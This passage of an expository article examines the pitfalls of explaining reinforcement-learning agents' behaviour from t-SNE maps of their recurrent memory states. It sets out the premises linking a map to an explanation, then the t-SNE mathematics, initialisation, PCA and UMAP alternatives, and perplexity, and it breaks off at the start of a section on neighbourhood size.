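# Pitfalls of explaining an agent's behaviour with t-SNE maps of its internal memory

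## An agent's memory, and the step from a map of it to an explanation

A t-SNE map of an agent's memory is a scatter plot in which each dot represents the contents of a neural network's memory at one moment. Researchers draw these maps to find out what a trained agent, such as a program that plays a video game or steers a robot, keeps track of while it acts. The memory is a vector, a list of often a hundred or more numbers, which is too many to plot directly. The t-SNE algorithm (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) gives each vector a position on a plane so that near neighbours stay near. The dots usually form patches, and when researchers colour them by what was happening at the time, the colours often line up with the patches.

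The map alone is not enough to conclude that the patches are the agent's goals or strategies, or that the map explains how the agent behaves. That conclusion also depends on what the researchers recorded, how t-SNE transformed the recording, and what the agent does with its memory. Even a map that looks entirely convincing can be misleading about any of these.

### Why an agent needs memory

An agent is a trained system that repeatedly receives an observation, such as a camera image, and chooses an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose. In the work discussed here, the policy is a neural network, usually trained with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network so that the agent collects more reward. An episode is one run from a starting situation to success, failure or a time limit.

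A single observation seldom contains everything the agent needs. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which introduced the Atari-playing agent DQN (deep Q-network), points out that even a full game screen is a partial view, because many internal states of the game look the same on it. A first-person camera shows even less, since most of the world is behind a wall or behind the agent.

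Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, used a maze that makes it easy to measure how much forgetting slows an agent. Their I-maze has a central corridor and four arms, with the goal hidden in an alcove of one arm. The goal stays in the same place during an episode and moves between episodes. Each time the agent reaches the goal, it restarts in the corridor and has to find the goal again. The best agent without memory took 9.3 seconds on average to find the goal the first time and 9.0 seconds on later trips, so the first visit barely helped it. The best agent with a single recurrent memory layer took 15.3 seconds the first time and 3.2 seconds afterwards.

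Not every task shows such a gap. In the smaller of two mazes whose goal never moved, memoryless agents reached 83% of the human score, and Mirowski and colleagues suspect that they did so by reacting to what they saw or by following walls. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) tests five memory architectures and one network without memory on a task at the other extreme. The agent must find an invisible path by trial and error, and each false step sends it back to the start. With an added reward for exploring, the best memory architecture succeeded in 63% of test episodes and the memoryless network in almost none. An agent can solve tasks between these extremes partly by memory and partly by reacting to what it sees, so a map of its memory may show a good deal that has little to do with its success.

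In theory an agent with a partial view should act on its whole history of observations and actions. In practice it acts on a summary. Deep reinforcement learning approximates the history with a recurrent state, a vector of fixed length that the network updates at each time step and carries over to the next. This vector is the memory state, and many papers call it the hidden state. Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf (2019), in *DRLViz*, a tool for inspecting the memory of an agent that plays the video game Doom, write the update as

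$$h_t = \Psi(h_{t-1}, f_t)$$

Here $f_t$ denotes the features that earlier layers of the network extract from the current image, $h_{t-1}$ is the memory state from the previous step, and $\Psi$ is a learned function. A final layer $\xi$ computes the action from the memory state alone, $a_t = \xi(h_t)$. In the Doom agent, $h_t$ consists of 128 numbers between -1 and 1. The final layer turns them into probabilities for five movements, and the trained agent makes the most probable one.

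Since $h_{t-1}$ depends on $h_{t-2}$ and $f_{t-1}$, the memory state can hold traces of anything the agent has seen since the episode began. The agent can therefore act differently on two identical images if it reached them by different routes. But the vector's fixed size limits how much it can hold. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) lists this among the weaknesses of recurrent networks, because everything the agent remembers has to pass through the vector.

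Training does not assign a meaning to any single one of the 128 numbers. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) attributes the difficulty of reading such a memory to its many continuous dimensions and to the gates that update it, which are learned switches that control how much old content is kept at each step. Some gated networks also require a choice of which vector to map. The Doom agent's network, a gated recurrent unit (GRU), carries one vector from step to step, but the older LSTM (long short-term memory) carries two, a cell vector and an output vector, and maps of the two may look different.

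### Other things that go by the name of memory

A network without recurrence also produces vectors that researchers can record and map. These are its activations, the outputs of its units for one input, and they carry nothing over from earlier steps. DQN is such a network, and it gets a little history through frame stacking, which means that it receives several recent screens as a single input. DRQN, a successor from 2015, dropped the stack and used an LSTM that receives one frame at a time. A map of DQN's activations can show which inputs the network treats alike, but not what the agent remembers from earlier in the game. Researchers also use "hidden state" for activations in networks without recurrent memory, so a reader has to check which kind of vector the dots represent.

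DQN does have a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which the training procedure draws examples. DQN's developers reported in Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* that disabling the buffer severely reduced performance. But the buffer is only for training, and the agent does not consult it to choose a move. Malegaonkar and colleagues use the word "memory" only for the recurrent state, not for replay buffers.

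In agents built on language models, "memory" has yet another meaning. It is often a file of plain-text notes, which people can read, or a database of passages. Software searches the database by comparing vectors, then pastes the passages it finds into the model's input. One could run t-SNE on those vectors, but the map would show which passages resemble one another and would not directly show the state from which the network computes its next action.

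### A short history of the maps

The best-known early map is of a memoryless agent. In 2015 DQN's developers published a t-SNE plot of the activations in the network's last hidden layer during games of Space Invaders, combining dots from the agent's play and a human's. A year later Mirowski and colleagues applied t-SNE to recurrent memory in the I-maze. In 2018 Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues mapped the internal states of an agent that plays Capture the Flag, a team game in which each side tries to steal the other's flag, and coloured the dots by the situation in the game (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*).

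By then such plots were routine. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which describes a public collection of trained Atari agents, includes a t-SNE tool because research papers often use these plots to "summarize behavior". The following year Jaunet and colleagues added a t-SNE view to their Doom tool, and all three experts who tried the tool rated that view the most useful. Jaunet and colleagues were more reserved about Mirowski's plots, writing that such a projection gives an effective overview of an agent's memory but limited information on the role the memory plays.

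Researchers still make these maps. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has t-SNE plots of recurrent agents at successive stages of training. *General Covariant Action Modeling* (2026) uses three-dimensional t-SNE to see whether the hidden states of a robot-control model group by task. *Hierarchical Learning for Maze Navigation* (2025) calls t-SNE the "clearest qualitative evidence" that the inside of its network mirrors the layout of the maze. The last plot shows activations for locations in the maze and involves no recurrent memory, but the reasoning from picture to conclusion is the same.

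### Local and global explanation

Research on explainable reinforcement learning distinguishes two kinds of explanation that a picture like this might offer. A local explanation accounts for one action, such as turning left at a junction, while a global explanation accounts for how the agent behaves across the situations it can meet. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, adopts this distinction from earlier surveys and refines it according to whether a method sets out to explain a single action, a sequence of actions, or the whole policy. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) makes a similar distinction but also counts explanations of the agent's task and of how it learned as global.

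Many familiar tools explain only one decision at a time. An attention map, for example, highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a decision. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) criticises attention maps for giving no insight into how an agent uses its memory, even when researchers apply them to recurrent policies. A t-SNE map seems to fill this gap because it shows the agent's memory at thousands of moments at once.

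Saulières classes t-SNE maps among methods that explain the policy, which makes them global explanations by intent. Of the papers Saulières sorts under policy explanation, 88 construct a readable policy, such as a decision tree or a set of rules. Ten rely on visual analysis, and only three of those visualise the network's internal vectors, all for DQN agents on Atari games. Many more papers print a t-SNE plot somewhere, which suggests that the maps mostly serve as supporting figures and that few people have studied them as a method of explanation. It is also unclear how well people read them. Takagi, Tabalba and colleagues (2024) point out in *Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning* that earlier researchers who inferred an agent's behaviour from the paths between dots presented their own case studies but no trials with other users.

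A global explanation is also a much stronger claim than a local one, which has to be right about only one decision. A global explanation has to cover unrecorded decisions, including those in situations the agent hasn't met yet, but a scatter plot contains only recorded moments.

### Four premises between the map and the explanation

Written out in full, the argument from a map to a global explanation needs four premises:

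1. The recorded memory states represent the agent's conduct.
2. The map preserves the relations between memory states that the reader relies on.
3. The visible groups match the situations or goals that the reader names them after.
4. The agent's actions depend on what distinguishes the groups.

If all four premises hold, the reader may conclude that the agent's behaviour follows the named situations or goals, both in the recorded episodes and beyond them. A visible group is a set of dots that looks separate on the map. A cluster is a set of memory states that lie closer to one another than to the rest in the original space of 128 or 256 dimensions. Premise 2 allows a reader to infer a cluster from a visible group.

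The I-maze maps are a good test case because Mirowski and colleagues explained how they read them. They recorded the cell vectors of two agents at every step over multiple episodes and coloured each dot by the location of the goal. The map for the agent with one LSTM had four distinct groups, one for each goal. The other agent had two stacked LSTMs and computed its policy from the second. The map of this second LSTM had two main groups, each combining the goals in two diagonally opposite arms. The same series of moves leads to either of these arms (straight on, then left twice, in their example). They concluded that the second LSTM holds two sub-policies instead of four, and that the first LSTM supplies the information about which goal is current.

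The plots were introduced as a way to visualise the agent's policy, but each dot represents a memory state, which is the input to the policy's last step. That step is the function $\xi$, which turns the memory state into an action. The map shows neither $\xi$ nor the actions.

**Premise 1** concerns the recording. The I-maze dots come from a single maze and, for the stacked agent, from one of its two memory layers. They may be good evidence about how that layer works in that maze, but they are weak evidence about how the agent navigates elsewhere, and Mirowski and colleagues confined their claim to the maze. Other papers plot vectors that don't come from the agent's memory. Pandev (2025), in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, compared five agents on the platform game CoinRun and took compact, well-separated groups on a plot as a sign of meaningful abstraction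 inside the agent. The plotted vectors came from a separate network, an autoencoder that Pandev trained to compress the screens each agent had visited. Such a plot can show that two agents spent their time in different parts of the game, but it doesn't measure either agent's internal state.

Even with the right vectors, a map describes one network at one point in its training. *An Atari Model Zoo* mentions that separate training runs are hard to compare, because each run produces its own internal representation and there is no obvious way to put two of them on one plane. A single network's representation can also change during training. In *Investigating Action Encodings*, the memory states of one of the recurrent agents were well separated by the preceding action after 100,000 training steps. By 300,000 steps they had mostly grouped by situation, whatever the action, so an explanation based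 on the earlier map would no longer have fit the agent.

**Premise 2** is about t-SNE itself, which is designed to keep near neighbours close together, though readers often rely on it for more than that. Reading two sub-policies off the I-maze map assumes that two visible groups mean two clusters, and that goals in the same group on the plane were also close together in 256 dimensions. The claim in *Hierarchical Learning for Maze Navigation* that the network's interior mirrors the maze requires even more, because the arrangement of the whole plot must be faithful, including the distances between far-apart regions. How faithful t-SNE can be is partly a mathematical question, and the answer differs from one feature of the plot to another. The I-maze reading can be checked without t-SNE by using a decoder, a simple classifier trained to read a fact about the situation from the memory state.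 If a decoder could tell all four goals apart from the second LSTM's vectors, the memory would still contain a distinction that the two groups on the map don't show.

Mirowski and colleagues trained decoders to predict the agent's position in the maze. The decoder was right 87.8% of the time for the agent with one LSTM and 68.5% of the time for the stacked agent whose memory they mapped. They suggest that a symmetrical policy doesn't need the exact position in a symmetrical maze, which fits the two groups in the map. The interpretation therefore has some support from outside the map, but decoding position doesn't show whether the goal can still be decoded from the agent's memory.

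**Premise 3** concerns the names. In the I-maze, the colours come from the simulator, so they reliably show which goal each dot belongs to, but the name "sub-policy" implies more than the colours show. Opposite branches of the maze share a series of moves, but they also look nearly identical apart from a few sparse visual cues, so a memory that mostly tracked the scenery might pool them too. The agent with one LSTM saw the same scenery, but its map kept the four goals apart, so the look of the maze alone does not force the pooling. The stacked agent's memory could still be pooling the branches because of either the shared moves or the similar scenery, and the dots would look much the same in both cases.

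The same ambiguity affects the robot model in *General Covariant Action Modeling*. The paper colours the model's hidden states by four tasks, including putting a carrot on a plate and an eggplant in a basket, to see whether the states group by the meaning of the task. But the tasks involve different objects, so a network that encoded only the objects on the table would also sort the states into four groups. The paper also includes a table of distances between hidden states within one task, which does not depend on a t-SNE plot.

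Two other recent papers give readers firmer evidence to compare with the plots. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) sets plots of a recurrent layer next to plots of the beliefs that a mathematically optimal agent would hold in the same task. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) plots an agent's memory with principal component analysis, a simpler linear projection, and also fits linear formulas that predict hidden facts of the task from the memory. It fits the formulas on 64 tasks and scores them on 256 others. The formulas recovered the position of a hidden key well in every training run, and the position of a door less well. The plots showed their pattern most clearly in one run, even though the formulas did as well in the others. A reader with only the plots might have concluded that the runs differed in what the agent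 remembered.

**Premise 4** is the one that a map says least about. It may seem to hold automatically, since the agent computes its action from the memory state and from nothing else. But it need not use all of the memory state. In the Doom agent the last step is a single layer,

$$\text{action probabilities} = \text{softmax}(W h_t + b)$$

where $W$ is a matrix with five rows and 128 columns, $b$ is a list of five constants, and softmax is a function that converts five scores into five probabilities. Adding the same amount to all five scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between scores count, and there are four independent differences. It follows that at most four directions in the 128-dimensional space affect the current action. Along the other 124 or more, two memory states can lie far apart and still produce exactly the same probabilities. t-SNE works with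 distances between whole vectors and takes no account of $W$, so it may well draw two such states in separate groups.

A difference in memory that has no influence on the present step can still change the agent's action fifty steps later, because the update $\Psi$ feeds $h_t$ into $h_{t+1}$. It can also fade without ever affecting anything. Finding out which happens requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing the memory state and observing what the agent then does.

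It is useful to consider the premises separately because the consequences differ depending on which one fails. If there is good evidence for the first three but none for the fourth, we know that the memory differs between the named situations, but not whether the agent acts on that difference. If only the first is in doubt, the explanation may be correct for the recorded episodes and wrong elsewhere. A failure of the second does the least lasting damage, provided that someone has established the third and fourth using the original vectors, because the explanation then doesn't depend on the map, which only suggested where to look.

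In each of these cases, the map still provides a hypothesis to test. Jaunet and colleagues treated their experts' readings of the Doom agent as "hints to formulate hypothesis" for others to examine statistically outside the tool. The reading of the I-maze can also be treated as a hypothesis. If the second LSTM really holds two sub-policies, the agent should head towards the other pair of arms when its memory state is replaced with one from the other visible group as it sets out from the corridor. A replacement from the same group, recorded at the same point of an episode with the opposite goal, should not change its turns.

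## How t-SNE places memory states on a plane

The second of the four premises, that a map preserves the relations a reader relies on, depends on how t-SNE works. The algorithm takes a list of memory states $x_1, \dots, x_n$, each a recorded $h_t$, and returns a list of points $y_1, \dots, y_n$ on the plane. Its input does not include the time step, episode, action or reward that went with each memory state. Researchers add those afterwards as colours. In *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, which introduced the algorithm, van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) likewise used the known classes of their images only to colour the dots.

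t-SNE turns the distances between memory states into affinities, computes a second set of affinities from the positions of the dots on the plane, and moves the dots to make the two sets match as closely as it can.

### Affinities between memory states

For each memory state $x_i$, the algorithm centres a Gaussian bell curve on $x_i$ and weights every other state $x_j$ by $g_{ij}$, the height of the curve at that state's distance. It then divides by the total, so that the weights sum to 1:

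$$g_{ij} = e^{-\|x_i - x_j\|^2/(2\sigma_i^2)}, \qquad p_{j|i} = \frac{g_{ij}}{\sum_{k \neq i} g_{ik}}$$

The result is the probability of picking state $j$ when drawing a neighbour for state $i$ at random with these weights. The width $\sigma_i$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The algorithm computes a separate width for each state from the perplexity setting.

Suppose memory state A has squared distances of 1, 4 and 9 to states B, C and D, and $\sigma = 1$. The heights of the curve are $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.607$, $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$ and $e^{-4.5} \approx 0.011$, which add up to 0.753. Dividing by this total gives affinities of about 0.81 for B, 0.18 for C and 0.01 for D. D is only three times as far from A as B is, but its affinity is about 55 times smaller. If D were 100 units away instead of 3, the affinities of B and C would hardly change (0.82 and 0.18). The affinities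 therefore lose most of the information about how far away D is before t-SNE places any dots.

The affinity $p_{D|A}$ generally differs from $p_{A|D}$, because the widths and the totals differ. t-SNE averages the two and divides by the number of states:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

The averaging is meant to handle outliers. Van der Maaten and Hinton explain that a simpler formula, which divides by one total for all pairs, would give a state far from all others tiny affinities with every other state, so its position on the map would barely affect the quantity t-SNE minimizes. With the averaging, each state's affinities add up to more than $1/(2n)$.

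D's influence on A therefore also depends on what else is near D. In a recording of thousands of states, D will usually have many neighbours closer than A, so $p_{A|D}$ is tiny too and D hardly influences where t-SNE places A. But if the four states are the whole data set and lie on a line, with B and C on one side of A and D on the other, then A is the closest state to D. With $\sigma = 1$ throughout, $p_{A|D}$ is about 0.97, and the average for the pair is 0.49, not far below the 0.65 for A and B.

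### The cost of a map

For the dots on the plane, t-SNE computes affinities from a different curve, the Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom. The height of this curve for a pair of dots is $w_{ij}$, and dividing by the total over all pairs gives the affinity:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + \|y_i - y_j\|^2}, \qquad q_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_{k \neq l} w_{kl}}$$

It then looks for positions that minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

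$$C = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \ln \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

The cost $C$ is zero if the two sets of affinities are identical. Each mismatch is weighted by $p_{ij}$, so separating true neighbours is penalised more than placing dissimilar states together. If two true neighbours with $p_{ij} = 0.01$ are placed so far apart that $q_{ij} = 0.0001$, the pair adds $0.01 \times \ln 100$, or about 0.046, to the cost. If two dissimilar states with $p_{ij} = 0.0001$ are placed so close together that $q_{ij} = 0.01$, their term is about $-0.0005$, which slightly lowers the sum. This second error is penalised only indirectly, because the $q_{ij}$ must add up to 1 and a higher value for dissimilar states leaves less for true neighbours.

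Calder, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization*, describe this asymmetry as part of the design, since a plane cannot preserve all the distances and t-SNE sacrifices the large ones first. In a map of memory, the t-SNE objective therefore penalizes separating similar memory states more than it penalizes placing dissimilar ones side by side.

t-SNE preserves even a point's nearest neighbours only partially. *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings* (Böhm, Berens and Kobak, 2020) measured this on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. On average, only 34% of an image's 15 nearest neighbours were still among its 15 nearest on the t-SNE map. The digits still formed ten clearly separate groups, so a map can show clear groups even when most of the points' nearest neighbours have changed.

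### Attraction and repulsion

It helps to write $Z$ for the sum of all the $w_{ij}$, so that $q_{ij} = w_{ij}/Z$. Up to a constant that the positions of the dots cannot change, the cost becomes

$$C = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \ln\left(1 + \|y_i - y_j\|^2\right) + \ln Z$$

The first term falls when neighbours move together, and the second falls when the dots spread out. Differentiating with respect to the position of one dot gives the gradient:

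$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i} = 4\sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij}\, w_{ij}\,(y_i - y_j) \;-\; 4\sum_{j \neq i} q_{ij}\, w_{ij}\,(y_i - y_j)$$

At each iteration, t-SNE moves every dot slightly against its gradient. The first sum pulls the dot towards its neighbours, and the second pushes it away from every other dot. On balance, two dots attract each other if $p_{ij}$ is larger than $q_{ij}$ and repel each other if it is smaller. This repulsion separates dots that start out close together but represent dissimilar memory states, even though a single such pair adds little to the loss.

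The second sum does not contain $p_{ij}$, so the memory states affect the map only through the attraction. The repulsion depends only on the dots' current positions.

The pull between two neighbours is proportional to $d/(1+d^2)$, where $d$ is their distance on the map. It is strongest at $d = 1$ and drops to a tenth of that at $d = 20$. So if two halves of a cluster drift apart early on, only a weak force pulls them back towards each other. Van der Maaten and Hinton counted the existence of this force as an advantage over earlier methods, but it isn't always strong enough to reunite the halves. In *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, a guide for biologists who map the gene activity of individual cells, Kobak and Berens (2019) report that with far more than 100,000 points, the default settings tend to leave continuous clusters in several pieces.

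### The crowding problem

SNE, the predecessor of t-SNE, used a Gaussian curve on the plane as well. Its maps suffered from what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. If the data fill ten dimensions, doubling the radius of a ball around one point multiplies its volume by 1,024, while doubling the radius of a disc on the plane multiplies its area by only 4. The plane therefore has far too little room for all the moderately distant points, and a map that shows small distances accurately has to place most of them much too far out. Each of these points pulls slightly towards the middle, and together the pulls crush the map into a ball without gaps.

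The Student curve has a heavy tail, so it falls off slowly. The Gaussian curve of SNE, $e^{-d^2}$, drops to 0.018 at a distance of 2, but the Student curve reaches that value only at about 7.3. Two moderately dissimilar states can therefore sit far apart on the map without being pulled back together, and gaps open up between groups. Some of the white space on a t-SNE map comes from this choice of curve, and SNE would leave less white space when mapping the same memory states.

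Calder and colleagues studied how SNE and t-SNE behave as the number of points grows without limit. In SNE, the attraction strongly penalises jumps, where similar data end up far apart on the map. In t-SNE, this penalty grows only logarithmically with the size of the jump. For the simplest case, where t-SNE maps data from one line to another, they proved that there is exactly one smooth best arrangement, but also infinitely many arrangements with cuts that are equally good in a relaxed sense. This agrees with the common observation that t-SNE sometimes cuts continuous data at seemingly arbitrary places.

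No curve can make up for all the missing dimensions. In ten dimensions, eleven points can all be the same distance from one another, but on a plane only three can. In *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, Li and Mossel (2026) proved that the best map of such a set, by t-SNE's own objective, puts all eleven dots in the same place. This is because equal distances give equal affinities, which eleven dots on a plane can match only if every distance between them is zero. Li and Mossel suggest that t-SNE may be useful partly because it stops at other arrangements before it finds the best one.

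### Where the search starts and where it stops

The cost has many local minima, arrangements that no small movement of the dots can improve. In *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, Haridas and Murray (2026) studied data with perfect rotational symmetry. Assuming two conjectures, they proved that infinitely many arrangements have a gradient of zero, including some with groups that the data do not contain. When the gradient is zero, t-SNE has no direction in which to move the dots. The final arrangement depends on where the dots start and how t-SNE moves them at the beginning.

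**Early exaggeration** multiplies all the $p_{ij}$ by a constant during the first iterations. Attraction then dominates, and similar states collect in tight knots with empty space between them. The knots can move past one another into a better overall arrangement before the algorithm removes the factor and they expand. Van der Maaten and Hinton used a factor of 4 for the first 50 of 1,000 iterations. In *Barnes-Hut-SNE*, van der Maaten (2013) raised the factor to 12 and the duration to 250 iterations because he found that exaggeration matters more in larger data sets, where groups have less room to move.

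Early exaggeration changes which local minimum the search reaches, but not the final cost function, because the factor is back to 1 by the end of the run. In Li and Mossel's experiments, the map at the end of this phase differed a good deal from the finished map, with tighter clusters and less structure inside them, so a run that stops too soon shows more compact groups than a complete one.

Leaving the exaggeration on throughout changes what t-SNE minimises. Böhm and colleagues tested the effect on a chain of 20 Gaussian clouds in 50 dimensions, each six standard deviations further along one axis than the last. They started from random positions and switched off early exaggeration to isolate the effect of the cost function, which made the test a hard one. Ordinary t-SNE showed 20 separate islands and completely lost the order of the chain. With a permanent exaggeration factor of 30, the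 map showed the chain, but the individual clouds almost disappeared. The islands reflected real separation, since the clouds barely overlapped, but a memory that moved through 20 stages in a fixed order could also appear as 20 unrelated groups.

**Initialisation**, the choice of starting positions, mainly affects the overall layout. The original algorithm draws these positions at random, and a number called the seed determines the draw. The usual alternative is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most. Each dot then starts at its coordinates along the first two directions, scaled down so that the dots form a tiny cloud.

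Kobak and Linderman (2021), in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, compared random and PCA starts on 7,000 points from a slightly noisy circle. Although a circle fits on a plane without distortion, t-SNE produced a knot from the random start and a circle from the PCA start. If an agent's memory states formed such a loop as it patrolled a ring of corridors, the knot would suggest crossings that don't exist.

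They also tested three real data sets of 320,000 to 820,000 cells. For each, they mapped random subsamples and correlated the cells' coordinates with those on the map of the full set. The correlations were 0.29, 0.33 and 0.06 with random starts, and 0.95, 0.98 and 0.92 with PCA starts. PCA starts also preserved the distances between cells better, raising the correlations for distance from 0.32, 0.36 and 0.18 to 0.59, 0.66 and 0.28. On the third data set, then, the PCA start gave nearly the same layout every time, but that layout still preserved distances poorly.

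Kobak and Berens argue that a random start imposes more structure of its own than a PCA start does, because the arrangement of the groups then depends mostly on the seed. In their tests, the PCA start also preserved near neighbours just as well, so it is the better default. However, runs that begin from the same positions will agree whether or not the layout is right, so comparing them no longer tests the layout.

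With random starts, agreement between runs is more informative. *Optimal Transport Meets t-SNE* (2026), which tests five variants of the algorithm, shows maps of the same blood cells from three seeds. The major groups were recognisable in every map, but their relative positions changed. *The Tree-SNE Tree Exists* (2025) suggests that structures that persist across several random starts are likely to be trustworthy. This is a reasonable way to rule out effects of a particular seed, but it cannot catch distortions caused by the cost function, which is the same in every run.

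Some researchers run t-SNE several times and keep the map with the lowest loss. *An evaluation of how connectopic mapping reveals visual field maps in V1*, a brain-imaging study, used the best of five runs. However, Haridas and Murray show cases where a lower loss goes with a worse picture. Van der Maaten and Hinton defended the practice for SNE, arguing that a visualisation is meant to show the structure of the data at hand, not to generalise to new data. This defence fails for a global explanation of an agent, because the purpose of such an explanation is to generalise.

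### Two shortcuts

Before running t-SNE, researchers usually shorten the vectors with PCA, to 30 numbers in the original paper and 50 in many later ones. This saves time and removes some noise. Van der Maaten and Hinton judged that it did not severely distort the distances between their images, but researchers need to check this separately for memory states. Shortening the Doom agent's 128 numbers to 50 discards the 78 directions along which the memory varies least. The few directions that affect the agent's current action may be among them, so a small but decisive difference in memory could disappear before t-SNE begins.

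The second shortcut is the Barnes-Hut approximation. The plain algorithm compares every pair of points, which becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 points. An agent that acts ten times a second produces that many memory states in 17 minutes. Van der Maaten reduced the work in two ways. For each state, the program keeps the affinities only for its nearest neighbours, which number three times the perplexity, and sets the rest to zero. To calculate the repulsion, it divides the map into square cells and treats the points in a small, distant cell as a single weighted point at their centre of mass. Mapping all 70,000 MNIST digits took 645 seconds, whereas the plain algorithm would have taken days.

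The approximation barely reduces the map's quality by van der Maaten's measure, which was how often a dot's nearest neighbour on the map belonged to a different class. That measure does not test the arrangement of distant groups. With a perplexity of 30 and 10,000 memory states, each state has its own list of 90 neighbours. Only the states on its list and the states that list it attract it, so whether the others are fairly far away or extremely far does not affect the map.

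A t-SNE map mainly shows which points are near neighbours, and the exact distances between those neighbours matter less than one would expect from the formulas. Böhm and colleagues replaced the Gaussian affinities with a yes or no for whether one point was among the other's 15 nearest neighbours, and obtained almost the same map of the digits.

### Axes and new memory states

The t-SNE loss depends on the dots' positions only through the distances between them. Rotating, flipping or shifting the map leaves every $q_{ij}$ unchanged, so the new map is exactly as good as the original and the axes have no meaning. Even if the dots on the left of a map come from dangerous moments in a game, horizontal position is not a measure of danger. Starting from PCA usually fixes the map's orientation, but the dots then move, and their positions no longer correspond to the first two principal components.

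t-SNE produces only the coordinates $y_1, \dots, y_n$, not a formula that turns a memory state into a position. The standard algorithm therefore cannot add memory states from a new episode to an existing map, and running it again on the old and new states together may move all the dots.

Kobak and Berens add a new point to an existing t-SNE map by placing it at the median position of its ten nearest neighbours among the points already there. They warn that this assumes the map contains points of the same kind, and that a point without a good match can land somewhere misleading. This matters when studying an agent, because the unmatched points are the interesting ones. A memory state from a situation the agent has never met would still land in or between familiar groups, and the map would not show that it was new. Parametric t-SNE instead trains a neural network to compute map positions from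 the original vectors. The network can place any new memory state, but it was trained only on the recorded ones.

### PCA and UMAP as alternatives

PCA can also draw the map by itself. It subtracts the average memory state $\bar{x}$ and multiplies the result by a fixed matrix,

$$y = V^{\top}(x - \bar{x})$$

where the two columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, chosen so that the dots spread out as much as possible. Each axis is a known weighted sum of the memory's numbers, the same data always give the same plot (apart from mirror images), and a new memory state goes through the same formula. A projection of this kind can shrink distances but never stretch them. If two dots lie far apart on a PCA plot of the unscaled vectors, the memory states are at least that far apart, which is a guarantee that t-SNE cannot give. Dots that overlap on a PCA plot, on the other hand, may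 differ greatly in the directions that it leaves out.

Kobak and Berens measured the trade-off on artificial data from 15 clouds in 50 dimensions, grouped into three larger classes. Default t-SNE kept 13% of each point's ten nearest neighbours, and PCA kept almost none. The correlation between original distances and distances on the map was 0.51 for t-SNE and 0.85 for PCA. The PCA plot showed the three classes but not the clouds within them, while t-SNE showed all 15 clouds but placed the isolated ones arbitrarily. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) accordingly describes t-SNE as a way to visualise local neighbourhoods, not as a general method of dimension reduction.

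UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), a popular alternative since 2018, is much closer to t-SNE. It also pulls neighbours together and pushes other dots apart, but it computes only a small random sample of the pushes at each step. Böhm and colleagues found that this weakens the repulsion so much that UMAP maps resemble t-SNE maps with a permanent exaggeration of about 4, with denser groups and more white space. At that setting, t-SNE kept only 12% of the nearest neighbours in the MNIST digits, and UMAP did about as badly. Kobak and Linderman attributed UMAP's reputation for preserving the overall layout better to its non-random default starting positions. When they started it from random positions, its layouts were about as hard to reproduce as t-SNE's, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.24.

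## Perplexity and the other choices that decide which states are neighbours

The four-state example used a width of $\sigma = 1$ for every memory state. On a real recording, the widths $\sigma_i$ depend on the perplexity the researcher chooses, so perplexity largely determines which states attract one another.

### From perplexity to a width

The perplexity of memory state $i$ is 2 to the power of the entropy of its affinities:

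$$\text{Perp}_i = 2^{H_i}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_{j \neq i} p_{j|i} \log_2 p_{j|i}$$

The entropy $H_i$, measured in bits, increases as the affinities become more even. If a state has $k$ neighbours with an affinity of $1/k$ each, the entropy is $\log_2 k$ and the perplexity is exactly $k$. This is why people describe perplexity as the effective number of neighbours. State A in the example had affinities of 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01 with B, C and D. Their entropy is about 0.79 bits and the perplexity is about 1.7, so A effectively has between one and two neighbours.

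t-SNE works in the other direction. The researcher sets the perplexity, and the program finds the width by repeatedly halving an interval. Suppose the target for A is 2. A width of 1 gives 1.7 and a width of 2 gives 2.8, so the answer lies between them. The midpoint, 1.5, gives 2.5, which is too high. Next, 1.25 gives 2.2 and 1.125 gives 1.9, and the search closes in on 1.16. At that width D's affinity is 0.04 instead of 0.01.

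The perplexity rises steadily with the width, so the search cannot settle on a wrong width. *Convergence analysis of t-SNE as a gradient flow for point cloud* (Jeong and Wu, 2024) gives the proof, which the original paper left out. For any perplexity between 1 and $n-1$, exactly one width fits, provided that no two states tie for nearest neighbour. For state A, the perplexity can range from 1 to 3.

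All states share the same perplexity, but the width of the curve around each state differs. *Large data limits and scaling laws for tSNE* (2024) describes this as an adjustment to local density, with a narrow curve where states are packed together and a wide one where they are sparse. A state from a situation unlike anything else in the recording therefore gets as many effective neighbours as any other state, however far away those neighbours are.

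### Too few neighbours and too many

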